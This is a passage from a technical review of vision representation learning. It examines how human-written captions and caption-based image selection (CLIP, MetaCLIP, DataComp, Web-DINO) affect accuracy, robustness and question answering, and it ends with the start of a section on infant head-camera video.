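With a temperature of 0.1, the Labrador's scores are 6, 4 and 1. The probability of its own caption is $e^6/(e^6 + e^4 + e^1) \approx 0.88$, so the loss is 0.13. The cup's caption has a probability of 0.99 and a loss of 0.01. The columns give the same values as the rows here, so the average loss is about 0.09, nearly all of it from the two dogs. To reduce the loss, the networks have to represent something that distinguishes the dogs' pictures, such as sand or flower beds.

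Now suppose both dogs have the caption "dog". The two captions get identical vectors, so the model can't give either picture's own caption a probability above one half. The loss can't fall below $\tfrac{2}{3}\ln 2 \approx 0.46$, and it approaches that value only when both dogs match the word equally well and the cup matches it badly. At that point, telling the two dogs apart would not lower the loss, just as it wouldn't if they shared a category label.

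Real captions usually lie between these cases. "Dog on a beach" and "dog in a garden" share a word, so the text network can give them partly similar vectors, and training then pulls the two pictures towards similar vectors too. If no caption mentions the dog's collar, training does little to make the network represent it. CLIP's training crops each picture at random but doesn't change its colours, so it doesn't teach the network to ignore colour. Whether the network learns to represent colour depends on how often people write "blue cup" rather than just "cup".

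After training, the text network can also be used to classify pictures. A user writes a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each category, and the program picks the phrase whose vector is nearest to the picture's. With this method, called zero-shot classification, CLIP matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without training on any of ImageNet's labelled pictures.

### How much of a label a caption contains

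Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, measured how often ordinary text names a picture's category. They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 of ImageNet's training pictures. The title contained the name of the ImageNet class for 52 per cent of these pictures, and at least one of the title, description and tags contained it for 94 per cent. Titles without the class name included "Reflected Duck", for a photograph of a drake, and "A Phone Call at Night", for one of a payphone.

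The second figure is probably much higher than it would be for ordinary photographs, because ImageNet's makers found their pictures by searching for the names of its classes. Fang and colleagues also looked for those names in the titles and descriptions of 15 million Flickr pictures that nobody had collected by category. Only 11.4 per cent had text that named exactly one class, and the number of matches per class ranged from one to 280,351.

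They then trained CLIP on the ImageNet pictures with different text. With the original titles, tags and descriptions, it reached 31.5 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. When they replaced this text with "a photo of a" and the class name, accuracy rose to 50.5 per cent. An ordinary classifier trained on the same pictures with labels reached 48.7 per cent. So CLIP's training works much like training with labels when the captions contain only labels, and the photographers' other words lowered its accuracy on this test. But the test only measures how well a network recognises ImageNet's categories, not what else it learned from words like "night" or "reflected".

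### A search with half a million queries

Radford and colleagues first considered training on YFCC100M, the Flickr collection of 100 million pictures. Many of these pictures have a file name as their title or camera settings as their description. Keeping only those with English titles or descriptions left 15 million, so the researchers built a new collection of 400 million picture-text pairs from the web.

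OpenAI built CLIP's dataset by searching for image-text pairs whose text included one of 500,000 queries. The list began with every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. OpenAI then added word pairs that occur together unusually often, the titles of Wikipedia articles that many people search for, and any WordNet synonym sets not yet on the list. WordNet was also the source of ImageNet's categories. CLIP's list is about 23 times as long as the full ImageNet's and isn't restricted to nouns that a picture can illustrate, but researchers collected pictures for both datasets by looking up words.

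Radford and colleagues also limited each query to 20,000 pairs, to roughly balance the collection by class. If the web had 10 million captions with "dog" and 300 with "guenon", the limit would reduce the ratio from about 33,000 to 1 to about 67 to 1, not counting dogs from other queries, such as breed names. The collection is still less balanced than ImageNet. It averages only 800 pairs per query, so most queries must have supplied far fewer than the limit.

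Human words therefore influenced CLIP twice: they determined which pictures it trained on and served as the training signal. OpenAI never released the collection, so outsiders cannot separate the two effects by retraining CLIP on the same pictures without the captions. As *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains, most replications have relied on open collections, chiefly LAION-400M and its successor, which has 5.85 billion pairs.

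### The same pictures with and without captions

Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022), in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, compared CLIP with SimCLR, the most similar image-only method. SimCLR learns by matching two altered copies of the same picture, while CLIP matches a picture with its caption. They trained a ResNet-50 with each method on the same pictures, using SimCLR's full set of augmentations, then ran linear probes on 12 other datasets, including pets, cars and flowers. The setups still differed in some ways; for example, CLIP had half as many negatives.

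After training on about 120,000 COCO pictures, SimCLR averaged 56.0 per cent and CLIP 57.5. Paid workers had written five captions for each picture, with instructions to describe the important parts, avoid proper names and use at least eight words. Picking one of the five at random each time a picture was used raised CLIP's average to 61.3. Without the matched augmentations, using only its usual crops, CLIP would have scored below SimCLR.

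Text from the web was less helpful. Santurkar and colleagues used 100,000 pictures from each of two web collections. One, Conceptual Captions, includes only text that met certain standards, with names replaced by general terms. "Justin Timberlake", for example, became "pop artist", which could also appear in captions for other singers. The other, from Flickr, has whatever titles people gave the pictures. The researchers also had BLIP, a network trained on pictures and text, write new captions. The scores are averages over the 12 tests.

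| Training pictures | SimCLR, no captions | CLIP, original captions | CLIP, one BLIP caption each | CLIP, five BLIP captions each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | 55.9 | 53.1 | 53.7 | 57.8 |
| Flickr | 55.5 | 34.7 | 54.8 | 58.8 |

Changing only the text paired with Flickr's pictures raised accuracy by 20 points. Flickr's titles are poor labels because people seldom restate what anyone can see in the photograph, as Santurkar and colleagues point out. They used BLIP to score how well each collection's captions described its pictures, and COCO scored highest and Flickr lowest. One captioned picture from COCO was about as useful for training as two from Conceptual Captions or five from Flickr.

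Consistent wording helped too. The researchers built artificial captions from COCO's object labels. When these captions listed every object in the picture and always used the same word for each type of object, CLIP averaged 59.2 per cent, higher than with a single human caption. Leaving out random objects lowered the average to 57.7, and also varying the synonyms lowered it to 56.6. So a single caption was most useful when it worked like a complete set of labels. With five captions per picture, however, human captions led to better results than any kind of artificial caption, so they must have contained something useful that the list of objects did not.

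A larger collection can make up for bad captions. CLIP overtook SimCLR at roughly 50,000 images from COCO, 200,000 from Conceptual Captions and 500,000 from Flickr. SimCLR hardly improved as the collections grew to 2 million images. Santurkar and colleagues conclude that a caption can be worth more than any number of images, which is a bold extrapolation from one image-only method and a fairly small network.

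### Captions compared with the choice of pictures

The advantage of captions looks smaller in an experiment with more pictures and larger networks. In *SLIP*, Mu, Kirillov and colleagues (2021) trained vision transformers on the 15 million Flickr pictures with English text. Some runs used CLIP, some used SimCLR, and some used SLIP, which adds the two losses together. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet.

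| Network | CLIP, linear | SimCLR, linear | SLIP, linear | CLIP, fine-tuned | SimCLR, fine-tuned | SLIP, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 59.3 | 58.1 | 66.4 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| Medium | 66.5 | 64.0 | 72.1 | 80.5 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| Large | 70.5 | 66.7 | 76.0 | 81.0 | 84.0 | 84.2 |

CLIP beat SimCLR by 1.2 to 3.8 points with frozen features, but trailed it at every size after fine-tuning on ImageNet's labels. The captions seem to have made ImageNet's categories easier for a linear classifier to separate, without giving the network a better starting point for fine-tuning.

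The choice of image-only method mattered about as much as the captions. MoCo v3, a later version of MoCo, scored 66.1 on the linear probe with the medium network and the same Flickr pictures, only 0.4 points below CLIP. When Mu and colleagues trained the medium network with SimCLR on ImageNet's pictures instead of Flickr's, the score rose by 10.5 points, about four times CLIP's lead over SimCLR. ImageNet's pictures had an advantage because the test used ImageNet's categories, but the comparison still shows that people can influence these scores more by choosing pictures than through captions.

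Adding the two losses worked better than either alone. To test whether both tasks needed the same photographs, Mu and colleagues took the pictures for SimCLR's loss from a separate set of 15 million. The score was practically the same, 72.0 instead of 72.1. Stronger alterations alone don't explain SLIP's gain, because CLIP with all of SimCLR's alterations scored 65.2, slightly worse than with crops alone. So matching altered copies probably teaches a network things that captions don't, such as details they leave out.

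### What made CLIP robust

CLIP became known partly for its accuracy on unusual pictures. Networks trained on ImageNet typically lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a new test set that imitates ImageNet's collection process, while CLIP loses about 6. Captions seemed a natural explanation, because a network trained on sentences might form more general categories.

Fang and colleagues tested this along with four other explanations: the number of training pictures, their content, the contrastive loss, and the phrases used in zero-shot classification. A more accurate network usually does better on unusual pictures as well, so they measured effective robustness:

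$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of network $f$ on ImageNet and $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the unusual pictures. The function $\beta$, fitted to networks trained on ImageNet, predicts the second accuracy from the first. If networks that score 75 per cent on ImageNet usually score 63 per cent on ImageNetV2, and CLIP scores 75 per cent on ImageNet but 69 per cent on ImageNetV2, its effective robustness is 6 percentage points.

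When trained on the ImageNet pictures with recovered Flickr text, CLIP had no more effective robustness than a classifier trained on the same pictures with labels. Starting from OpenAI's text network, which had learned from all 400 million pairs, made it more accurate but no more robust. SimCLR and other contrastive methods trained on ImageNet also had little or no effective robustness, which counts against the loss as the cause of the original CLIP's robustness. Earlier work had found that training on a random subset of the data lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness. In more than a hundred trials with different phrases, the choice of phrase didn't explain the original CLIP's robustness either.

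Changing the pictures did make a difference. Fang and colleagues took a network trained with SimCLR on the 15 million Flickr pictures and fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose text named exactly one ImageNet class, using that class as the label. They found the class names by matching words and used no text network. This classifier scored 35.7 per cent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 per cent on the unusual pictures, compared with 37.9 and 19.9 for CLIP trained on the whole collection. Its effective robustness was about the same as CLIP's.

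Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its training pictures, and that captions help indirectly, by making it easy to assemble a varied collection without consistent labels. The evidence for this is good, and it fits with SEER, which was robust after training on Instagram pictures without text. But people's words are still part of the explanation, because Fang and colleagues' classifier got its labels from captions, and OpenAI had found CLIP's varied pictures by searching for words.

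### Counting the examples of a concept

If captions work like labels, CLIP should recognise a concept better when more captions name it. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with 4,029 concepts from 27 test collections. For each concept, they counted the image-caption pairs in several training collections where the caption mentioned the concept and an image-tagging network detected it in the picture. They then compared these counts with the accuracy of CLIP models trained on those collections.

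Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count $n$:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} n$$

If $b$ were 10, going from 1,000 examples to 10,000 would add 10 points, and the next 10 points would take another 90,000 examples. The trend held for different networks and collections, and for models that generate pictures from text. It also held after the researchers removed the 50 million training pictures most similar to the tests, and in a collection of 30 million artificial pictures with artificial captions.

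The count is very close to a count of labelled examples. It includes a pair when the picture shows a wormsnake and the text contains the word "wormsnake", as a labelled collection would record. Udandarao and colleagues object to the term "zero-shot" because a model that does well on a concept has usually trained on many named examples of it. They also found that captions are often faulty labels. In the 15 million Flickr pictures, 36 per cent of pairs had no concept shared by the picture and its text. In LAION-400M the figure was only 5 per cent, probably because its makers had used CLIP to discard pairs that didn't match.

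More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in every collection. The researchers took 290 of the rarest, including eggnog and the tropical kingbird, and collected 130,000 test pictures of them. All 40 CLIP models they tested did much worse on these than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points, though the gap was smaller for larger models. Concepts that were common in one collection also tended to be common in the others, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.97, even though the collections' makers had used quite different methods. This suggests that what people photograph and write about online determines much of the mix, regardless of how a collection is curated.

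These results don't show whether the names or the pictures matter more. The trend also appeared when Udandarao and colleagues counted only captions or only pictures, and the two counts presumably rise together. A network trained on pixels alone might follow the same curve. A model can also fail a zero-shot test on wormsnakes either because it can't tell them from other snakes or because it hasn't learned the word. Linear-probe results for CLIP and for a pixel-only network, sorted by how common each concept was, would help separate these explanations.

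### Filtering captions with a trained CLIP

Most text on the web describes its picture badly, so the makers of later collections filtered it. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) turned filtering into a competition. Entrants in the filtering track pick one of four scales, with pools ranging from 12.8 million to 12.8 billion pairs. Each pair is a picture and its alt text, which web page writers supply to stand in for the picture. Everyone at the same scale starts with the same pool and chooses which pairs to keep. The organisers' fixed program then trains a CLIP model on those pairs and runs 38 tests on it. A second track also allows pictures from other sources. Before releasing the pool, the organisers removed sexual and offensive material and near-copies of test pictures, and blurred faces.

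One filter uses an existing CLIP model to score how well each picture matches its text, then discards pairs below a threshold. It would keep a photograph of a kettle with the text "steel kettle" but probably discard the same photograph with the text "click to enlarge". Another filter doesn't use the text. Like DINOv2's search, it keeps pictures whose features resemble those of ImageNet's training pictures.

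Gadre and colleagues combined their two most promising filters to make DataComp-1B, a collection of 1.4 billion pairs. A CLIP model trained on it had a zero-shot accuracy of 79.2 per cent on ImageNet. OpenAI's model of the same size scored 75.5 after training with the same amount of compute, and one trained on 2.3 billion pairs from LAION scored 73.1. The amount of training was fixed, enough to go through the largest pool once or the smaller, filtered collection about nine times. Repeating well-matched pairs worked better than adding badly matched ones, and the best filter beat no filtering by 6.9 points.

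Both filters bring in earlier human choices. Selecting images that resemble ImageNet's should raise accuracy on ImageNet almost by design. The CLIP score depends on what the scoring model learned from the captions it was trained on. If that model doesn't recognise a wormsnake, it may give a low score to a correctly captioned photograph of one, and the filter would then leave even fewer examples of a rare concept. The competition's 38 tests reduce the risk of fitting a collection to ImageNet alone, but most of them use categories or captions that people wrote.

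### Comparisons since 2025

By 2025, engineers usually preferred CLIP-style networks to DINO for letting language models answer questions about pictures. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether CLIP's advantage came from the captions or just from its larger training collections. They trained CLIP and DINO from scratch on the same 10 million pictures from DataComp, with the same transformer design and number of passes. The scores are linear-probe accuracies.

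| Test | CLIP | DINO | *CLIP minus DINO* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8 | 66.4 | *−0.6* |
| ImageNetV2 | 53.0 | 53.5 | *−0.5* |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.7 | 92.1 | *−1.4* |
| Flowers | 78.7 | 80.7 | *−2.0* |
| Birds (CUB) | 52.3 | 43.0 | *+9.3* |
| Stanford Cars | 74.7 | 54.1 | *+20.6* |

The two scored almost the same on ImageNet, and their similar scores on ImageNetV2 agree with Fang and colleagues' conclusion about robustness. The large differences were in recognising birds and models of car. The flower results don't fit Liu and colleagues' conclusion that captions help with fine distinctions in general. More likely, captions help when people regularly write down a difference that is hard to see. Two saloon cars can look almost the same, but anyone selling one is likely to mention the make and model.

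They also looked for pictures that one network represented as very similar and the other didn't. CLIP tended to group pictures with the same kind of object or the same printed words, even when the style differed, while DINO tended to group pictures with similar colours and styles. So two networks with equal ImageNet accuracy, trained on the same photographs, can still group pictures differently.

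When Liu and colleagues connected CLIP and DINO to a language model, the two versions did about equally well on most questions, but CLIP's version scored 47.5 per cent on questions that required reading text in a picture and DINO's scored 40.0. Captions often repeat words that appear in the picture, such as a book's title, which would train CLIP to represent them. Changing the form of the caption loss, or using a text network that had already learned language, didn't improve the results.

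Both networks in this comparison depended on text written by people. DINO trained without the captions, but DataComp's pool contains only pictures that came with text, and if the 10 million pictures came from the filtered collection, a trained CLIP model had helped to choose them. The experiment shows what captions add as a training signal when both networks train on the same pictures.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that captions can change how features are organised even when accuracy barely changes. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) describes networks that were first trained with either captions or class labels, then fine-tuned on closely related categories. Captions did not improve accuracy, but methods that estimate which features an answer depends on found differences between the networks. Because both kinds of network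 had learned from human words, the comparison is of little use for judging training on images alone.

The other study, *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026), tested whether a network gives similar features to pictures of printed synonyms. Further training with captions raised a DINOv3 network's success at finding synonyms from about 2 to 11 per cent, even though the training pictures contained no detectable text. Spoken descriptions raised it to 8 per cent. Nine other networks barely changed, so captions may have mainly made it easier to use what this DINOv3 network had already learned from pixels.

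Liu and colleagues acknowledge that 10 million pictures is a small collection by current standards. Testing whether captions matter more or less with billions of pictures requires an image-only network trained on a CLIP-style collection. Web-SSL DINO is one example, since it learned from MetaCLIP's images, according to *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026).

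## Web-DINO and image-only training on pictures chosen by text

Liu and colleagues compared CLIP with DINO on 10 million pictures. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, ran a similar comparison on 2 billion. They trained CLIP on pictures with captions and used DINOv2's method to train other networks on the same pictures without captions. The largest of these image-only networks, which they call Web-DINO, matched CLIP at answering questions about pictures, a task on which image-only networks had usually done worse.

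However, captions had already influenced which pictures Web-DINO was trained on, because the pictures came from MetaCLIP, a procedure that selects images by the text beside them on the web. The experiment can therefore show whether a network needs captions as a training signal, but not whether it needs pictures selected using text.

### How MetaCLIP chooses pictures

OpenAI described its collection of CLIP's pictures only briefly. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying CLIP Data*, rebuilt the procedure from that description, starting with its list of 500,000 terms:

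| Source | Terms | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 86,654 | All synonym sets |
| Single words in English Wikipedia | 251,465 | Words that occur at least 100 times |
| Word pairs in English Wikipedia | 100,646 | Pairs that occur together unusually often |
| Titles of Wikipedia articles | 61,235 | The titles of much-viewed articles |

A program drops every picture whose caption contains none of these terms. Captions pass easily because the list includes words such as "of" and "the". About half of the English captions in a large web crawl passed, leaving 1.6 billion image-caption pairs with an average of 3.5 matches each.

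The next step is a cap on frequent terms. About 16,000 terms had more than 20,000 matches each, and together they accounted for roughly 95 per cent of all matches. Another 114,000 terms had no matches at all. If $c_e$ is the number of captions that contain term $e$ and $t$ is the cap, each term in a caption gives the pair a chance of $t/c_e$ of staying in the collection, or certainty if $c_e$ is below the cap. One success is enough, so for a caption with the set of terms $E$,

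$$P(\text{keep}) = 1 - \prod_{e \in E}\Big(1 - \min\big(1,\, t/c_e\big)\Big)$$

In the crawl, "photo" had 54 million matches and "a" had 50 million. With a cap of 20,000, a picture with the caption "a photo" has about one chance in 1,300 of staying. A picture with the caption "a photo of a guenon" is certain to stay if "guenon" has fewer than 20,000 matches, as it probably does. Under the algorithm Xu and colleagues describe, more than 20,000 captions containing "photo" must remain, because many of them also contain a rarer term, although Xu and colleagues write that only 20,000 remain. The cap mostly removes pictures whose captions contain only common words.

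Xu and colleagues measured the effect by giving the same CLIP network the same amount of training on different selections. Its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 57.4 per cent with 400 million English pairs that the program had not matched to the list, 60.8 with 400 million matched pairs, and 65.5 when they also applied the cap. Training on all 1.6 billion matched pairs gave only 61.9. But CLIP also learns from the captions, so these gains could come from better captions, and they don't show how much the selection would help a network that never sees the text.

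Xu and colleagues also say that the procedure minimises human priors, and it uses no trained network to judge the pictures. But people wrote the captions, and the list reflects what Wikipedia's editors wrote about and what its readers looked up. The list should also include the names of ImageNet's classes, because it draws on WordNet, and a picture whose caption names one of the rarer classes is almost sure to stay.

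### Two descriptions of the same data

Fan and colleagues call their pictures "curated through the MetaCLIP pipeline", though less curated than LVD-142M, the collection used to train DINOv2. In the DINOv3 paper, Siméoni and colleagues describe the same project as "scaling to larger models without data curation". Fan and colleagues' description is more accurate, because a program chose the pictures by their captions. Siméoni and colleagues may have meant that nobody had searched for pictures resembling a benchmark or clustered them by their features, which is true of MetaCLIP.

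It is unclear how strongly the cap shaped these 2 billion pictures, because Fan and colleagues don't state which cap applied. Xu and colleagues had used a looser cap of 170,000 to make a collection of 2.5 billion pairs. Fan and colleagues name the same 15 web snapshots that had given Xu and colleagues 1.6 billion matched pairs, which would be too few to supply 2 billion pictures.

### Answering questions with a frozen vision network

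Fan and colleagues relied mainly on visual question answering rather than linear probes. In this task, a system might have to say which of two objects is nearer the camera or read a value from a chart. A vision network can't do this alone, so they attached it to Llama-3 8B Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They first trained only a small adapter, which converts the vision network's features into input for the language model. Then they trained the adapter and the language model together on a large set of questions and answers about pictures. The vision network stayed frozen throughout, so its features already had to contain the necessary visual information.

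The 16 tests fall into four groups of four, with equal weight in the average: general questions, knowledge (such as science and mathematics), reading text and charts, and "vision-centric" questions about properties such as position and distance. Fan and colleagues trained CLIP and Web-DINO at five sizes, showing each network 2 billion pictures once each. The table gives scores in per cent.

| Parameters | Average, CLIP | Average, Web-DINO | Text and charts, CLIP | Text and charts, Web-DINO | Vision-centric, CLIP | Vision-centric, Web-DINO |
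|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 52.3 | 49.0 | 36.5 | 23.3 | 54.2 | 55.6 |
| 2 billion | 53.0 | 50.8 | 36.1 | 26.8 | 55.0 | 56.4 |
| 3 billion | 53.2 | 51.7 | 36.8 | 28.3 | 55.4 | 58.7 |
| 5 billion | 52.5 | 52.8 | 34.9 | 30.2 | 54.8 | 59.8 |
| 7 billion | 53.0 | 53.9 | 35.3 | 31.4 | 55.4 | 61.5 |

CLIP's average score hardly changed with model size, while Web-DINO's rose at every step and passed CLIP's at 5 billion parameters. Web-DINO led by only 0.3 points at that size and 0.9 at 7 billion. The largest Web-DINO was about 6 points better than CLIP on vision-centric questions but 4 points worse at reading text and charts.

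Longer training reduced Web-DINO's weakness on text and charts. After the largest model had processed 8 billion pictures, about four passes through the collection, its score for text and charts rose to 39.4 and its average to 55.2. It scored 86.5 per cent on the ImageNet probe, practically the same as the largest released MetaCLIP network, which scored 86.4. Captions therefore weren't necessary for separating ImageNet's categories either.

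Fan and colleagues' tables show a marked decline in other abilities after this extra training, although they write that there was none. The score for labelling pixels in ADE20K with a linear layer fell from 49.1 to 42.1, and the error in estimating distances in NYU Depth V2 rose from 0.380 to 0.491. DINOv3's developers had a similar problem with long training, which they addressed with Gram anchoring.

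The claim that image-only training scales better than CLIP also needs some caution. Fan and colleagues used each method's published settings, with batches of 3,072 pictures for Web-DINO and 32,768 for CLIP. With 2 billion pictures, Web-DINO gets about 650,000 updates and CLIP about 61,000, so the larger CLIP networks may have needed more updates or different settings. DINOv2's method also processes several crops of every picture, so training the two methods on the same number of pictures doesn't take the same amount of computation.

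Caption-trained networks can also reach this level at a much smaller size. Fan and colleagues tested one from Google, SigLIP 2, which has about 400 million parameters, at the same image resolution. It averaged 56.3, slightly above the 55.2 of the 7-billion-parameter Web-DINO, though it had processed 45 billion image-caption pairs in training. Captions look replaceable in these results, but they may still considerably reduce the network size needed.

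### Training on pictures that contain text

Many pictures on the web contain writing, on signs, labels and diagrams, so a network trained only on images could learn to read charts from the pixels. To test whether this explained the improvement, Fan and colleagues changed the proportion of such pictures in the training set.

Fan and colleagues had SmolVLM2, a small model that processes both pictures and text, answer yes-or-no questions about each picture. One filter kept the pictures that the model said contained any readable text, which made up 50.3 per cent of the collection. A stricter filter kept only those it said contained charts, tables or documents with readable text, which made up 1.3 per cent, or about 26 million pictures. They then trained networks with 2 billion parameters on each selection. Every run processed 2 billion pictures in total, including repeats, so the run on the smallest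 set used each picture about 77 times.

| Network and pictures | Average | General | Knowledge | Text and charts | Vision-centric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all pictures | 53.0 | 72.2 | 48.8 | 36.1 | 55.0 |
| Web-DINO, all pictures | 50.8 | 72.8 | 47.1 | 26.8 | 56.4 |
| Web-DINO, the 50.3% with text | 53.4 | 73.0 | 51.7 | 33.2 | 55.6 |
| Web-DINO, the 1.3% with charts and documents | 53.7 | 70.7 | 47.3 | 40.4 | 56.2 |

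The strictest filter raised Web-DINO's score for text and charts by 13.6 points, putting it 4.3 points above CLIP's. Its average rose by 2.9 points (the paper's text gives 2.6, which is the gain from the milder filter). The loss on other kinds of questions was surprisingly small for a network trained mostly on charts and documents. A Web-DINO with 1 billion parameters gained less overall from the same filter. Its score for text and charts rose by about 11 points, but its vision-centric score fell from 55.6 to 51.2, so its average rose only from 49.0 to 49.4.

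The average of 53.4 in the third row may be too high. In the detailed results, that network scored exactly 31.4 on both MathVista, a test of mathematical questions about pictures, and ChartQA, a test of reading charts. No other network in the paper scored above 22.4 on MathVista. If the MathVista score is a copying error and the true score was close to the unfiltered network's 15.9, the average would be about 52.4, slightly below CLIP's. The result for charts and documents doesn't depend on the MathVista score.

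Fan and colleagues conclude that filtering pictures can outperform supervision from captions. This is correct for the networks they compared, but they trained CLIP only on the unfiltered collection, and CLIP might also have become better at reading text if trained on more charts. When networks of this size were trained on the same pictures, CLIP scored 2.2 points higher on average and 9.3 points higher on text and charts. The experiment therefore shows that a good choice of pictures can make up for missing captions, but it did not test what captions would add to those same pictures.

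The filter is another way for human language to influence the training set, because SmolVLM2 had learned from text. The influence is narrow, since knowing whether a picture contains writing reveals little about whether it shows a dog or a cup. But the filter also reflects a human decision that charts and documents mattered. Yang and colleagues made the opposite decision for Pixio and reduced the number of text-heavy pictures. Each group chose its pictures partly by how it expected a vision network to be used.

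### Training on ImageNet alone

Fan and colleagues also trained Web-DINO networks only on the 1,000-class ImageNet, for 300 epochs. Networks with 1, 2, 3 and 5 billion parameters averaged 46.4, 46.0, 46.4 and 46.3 per cent on the question-answering tests. Larger networks did no better, whereas those trained on web pictures improved steadily with size. The scores overstate what the features contributed, since a language model can guess some answers from the question alone.

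Fan and colleagues take this as evidence that image-only training needs larger and more varied collections. That is probably right, but the runs also differed in length. Training for 300 epochs on ImageNet processes about 384 million pictures, less than a fifth of the 2 billion in the web runs. ImageNet also contains few charts and documents, so part of the difference comes from subject matter.

The released DINOv2 network is a more revealing comparison because it has the same design as the smallest Web-DINO and had processed about as many pictures, but from LVD-142M. At the same image resolution, DINOv2 averaged 49.3 and Web-DINO 49.0. With a network of this size, 2 billion pictures chosen by text were no more useful overall than 142 million chosen by likeness. Web-DINO outperforms DINOv2 only at larger sizes, and Fan and colleagues didn't train larger networks on LVD-142M, so it isn't known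 whether such networks would have improved as much.

Size also helped models trained by a method other than DINOv2's. Fan and colleagues trained masked autoencoders on the same web pictures, and the average score rose from 49.2 with 1 billion parameters to 51.5 with 5 billion. The largest scored 32.7 on text and charts, better than the Web-DINO of the same size, but did worse on the other groups. Masked autoencoders don't match altered copies, so the choice of alterations seems to matter little for this improvement.

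### Growing similarity to language models

Fan and colleagues suggest that image-only networks become useful to a language model because their features come to resemble the language model's. To test this, they gave pictures from Wikipedia to a vision network and the pictures' captions to the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Neither network had been trained to match the other.

The two networks produce vectors of different lengths, so it isn't possible to compare the vectors directly. A common solution is to compare neighbours. Let $V_i$ be the $k$ pictures whose features are closest to those of picture $i$, and $L_i$ the pictures whose captions are the $k$ closest to caption $i$ in the language model. The similarity for $n$ pairs is

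$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|V_i \cap L_i|}{k}$$

Suppose $k$ is 10 and picture $i$ shows a terrier. If three of the ten pictures nearest to it in the vision network have captions among the ten nearest to its own caption in the language model, the terrier contributes 0.3. The score is high when pictures that the vision network represents similarly have captions that the language model also represents similarly.

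Fan and colleagues measured the similarity of vision networks to Llama and found that the smallest Web-DINO was more similar than DINOv2. Increasing the network from 1 to 7 billion parameters raised the similarity a little more, and increasing the training data from 2 to 8 billion pictures raised it most. They conclude that vision networks develop features sensitive to text without explicit supervision from language.

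The first comparison is weak evidence for that, because the two networks trained on different pictures, and Web-DINO's were selected by their captions. Most terms on MetaCLIP's list came from Wikipedia, as did the pictures and captions in the similarity test, so the selection may have favoured the subjects that the test covered. The effects of size and training length are more convincing, because the collection stayed the same. But they show only that a larger or longer-trained network can extract more of this structure from text-selected pictures. Some of the structure could come from the world, because photographs of dogs resemble each other, and so do descriptions of dogs. It could also come partly from the mix of pictures or from the words printed in them.

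### Removing the text-based selection

Web-DINO is good evidence that a large network can do as well as CLIP on these tests without captions as a training signal. It is much weaker evidence on whether people's words matter. Apart from the ImageNet runs, where people had chosen the pictures by noun, every new network in the study trained on pictures selected by MetaCLIP. Fan and colleagues list uncurated collections as a subject for future work.

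The selection could matter in much the same way as DINOv2's search did, because it gives unusual animals, tools and buildings a larger share of the training set than they have on the web.

Comparisons with other projects suggest that choosing pictures by text has a modest effect on ImageNet accuracy. The smallest Web-DINO scored 84.7 per cent on the ImageNet probe, 1.4 points more than the network of the same design that Oquab and colleagues trained on random web pictures. The largest scored 86.0 per cent after processing 2 billion pictures, 1.2 points more than DINOv3's method achieved with raw Instagram pictures. These gaps are only a rough guide because the projects used different sources and amounts of training.

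Those experiments tested recognition and similar tasks, but not question answering, where Web-DINO caught up with CLIP. Pixio, a later attempt to use fewer human choices, doesn't settle the matter either, because its developers may also have selected their pictures by caption.

A direct test would take 2 billion random pictures from the same web pages, including pictures without captions, train Web-DINO models of several sizes on them, and repeat the 16 tests. Reading scores might not drop much, because Yang and colleagues found the raw web full of documents and other text-heavy pictures. Scores on questions about less common objects seem more likely to fall. An easier first step would be to keep the matching and remove only the cap, as Xu and colleagues did with CLIP. Because Web-DINO never sees the captions, any change in its scores would have to come from the mix of pictures.

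## Images that no photographer framed

Web-DINO's pictures, like those in nearly every other collection discussed so far, came from people who chose what to photograph and post. Sampling at random from Flickr or Instagram avoids selecting pictures by subject, but it keeps the photographers' choices. Researchers have also trained networks on images that nobody composed: video from cameras worn by infants, satellite and microscope images, and patterns generated by computer programs.

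Each of these image sources differs from ordinary photographs in more than framing. Head cameras record blurred pictures of only a few homes, for example, and fractals contain no objects. A lower score is evidence about framing only if those other differences can't explain it.

### Video from infants' heads

The SAYCam collection contains 472 hours of video from head cameras worn by three young children, usually for an hour or two a week, at ages between 6 and 31 months. An early study, *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020), found that features learned from this video without labels let a linear classifier recognise common things in a child's surroundings. Orhan and Lake then compared SAYCam with other sources of images in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2023).

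They took five frames per second, about 9 million in all, and trained a separate network on each child's frames and another on all three children's frames combined. They froze the features and tested them on nine tasks, including naming objects and places, outlining objects and following an object through a video. The table gives each network's average score as a percentage of the score the same design reached after training on all of ImageNet. All the trained networks in the table used DINO.

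| Training images | Who aimed the camera | Relative score |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.28 million photographs | Photographers | 100 |
| Kinetics, 200 hours of short YouTube clips | People filming an action | 74.5 |
| SAYCam, all 472 hours | Three children | 70.2 |
| SAYCam, child S, 194 hours | One child | 69.7 |
| A random tenth of ImageNet | Photographers | 69.7 |
| SAYCam, child A, 141 hours | One child | 66.5 |
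| Ego4D, 200 hours of head-camera video | About 50 adults | 65.6 |
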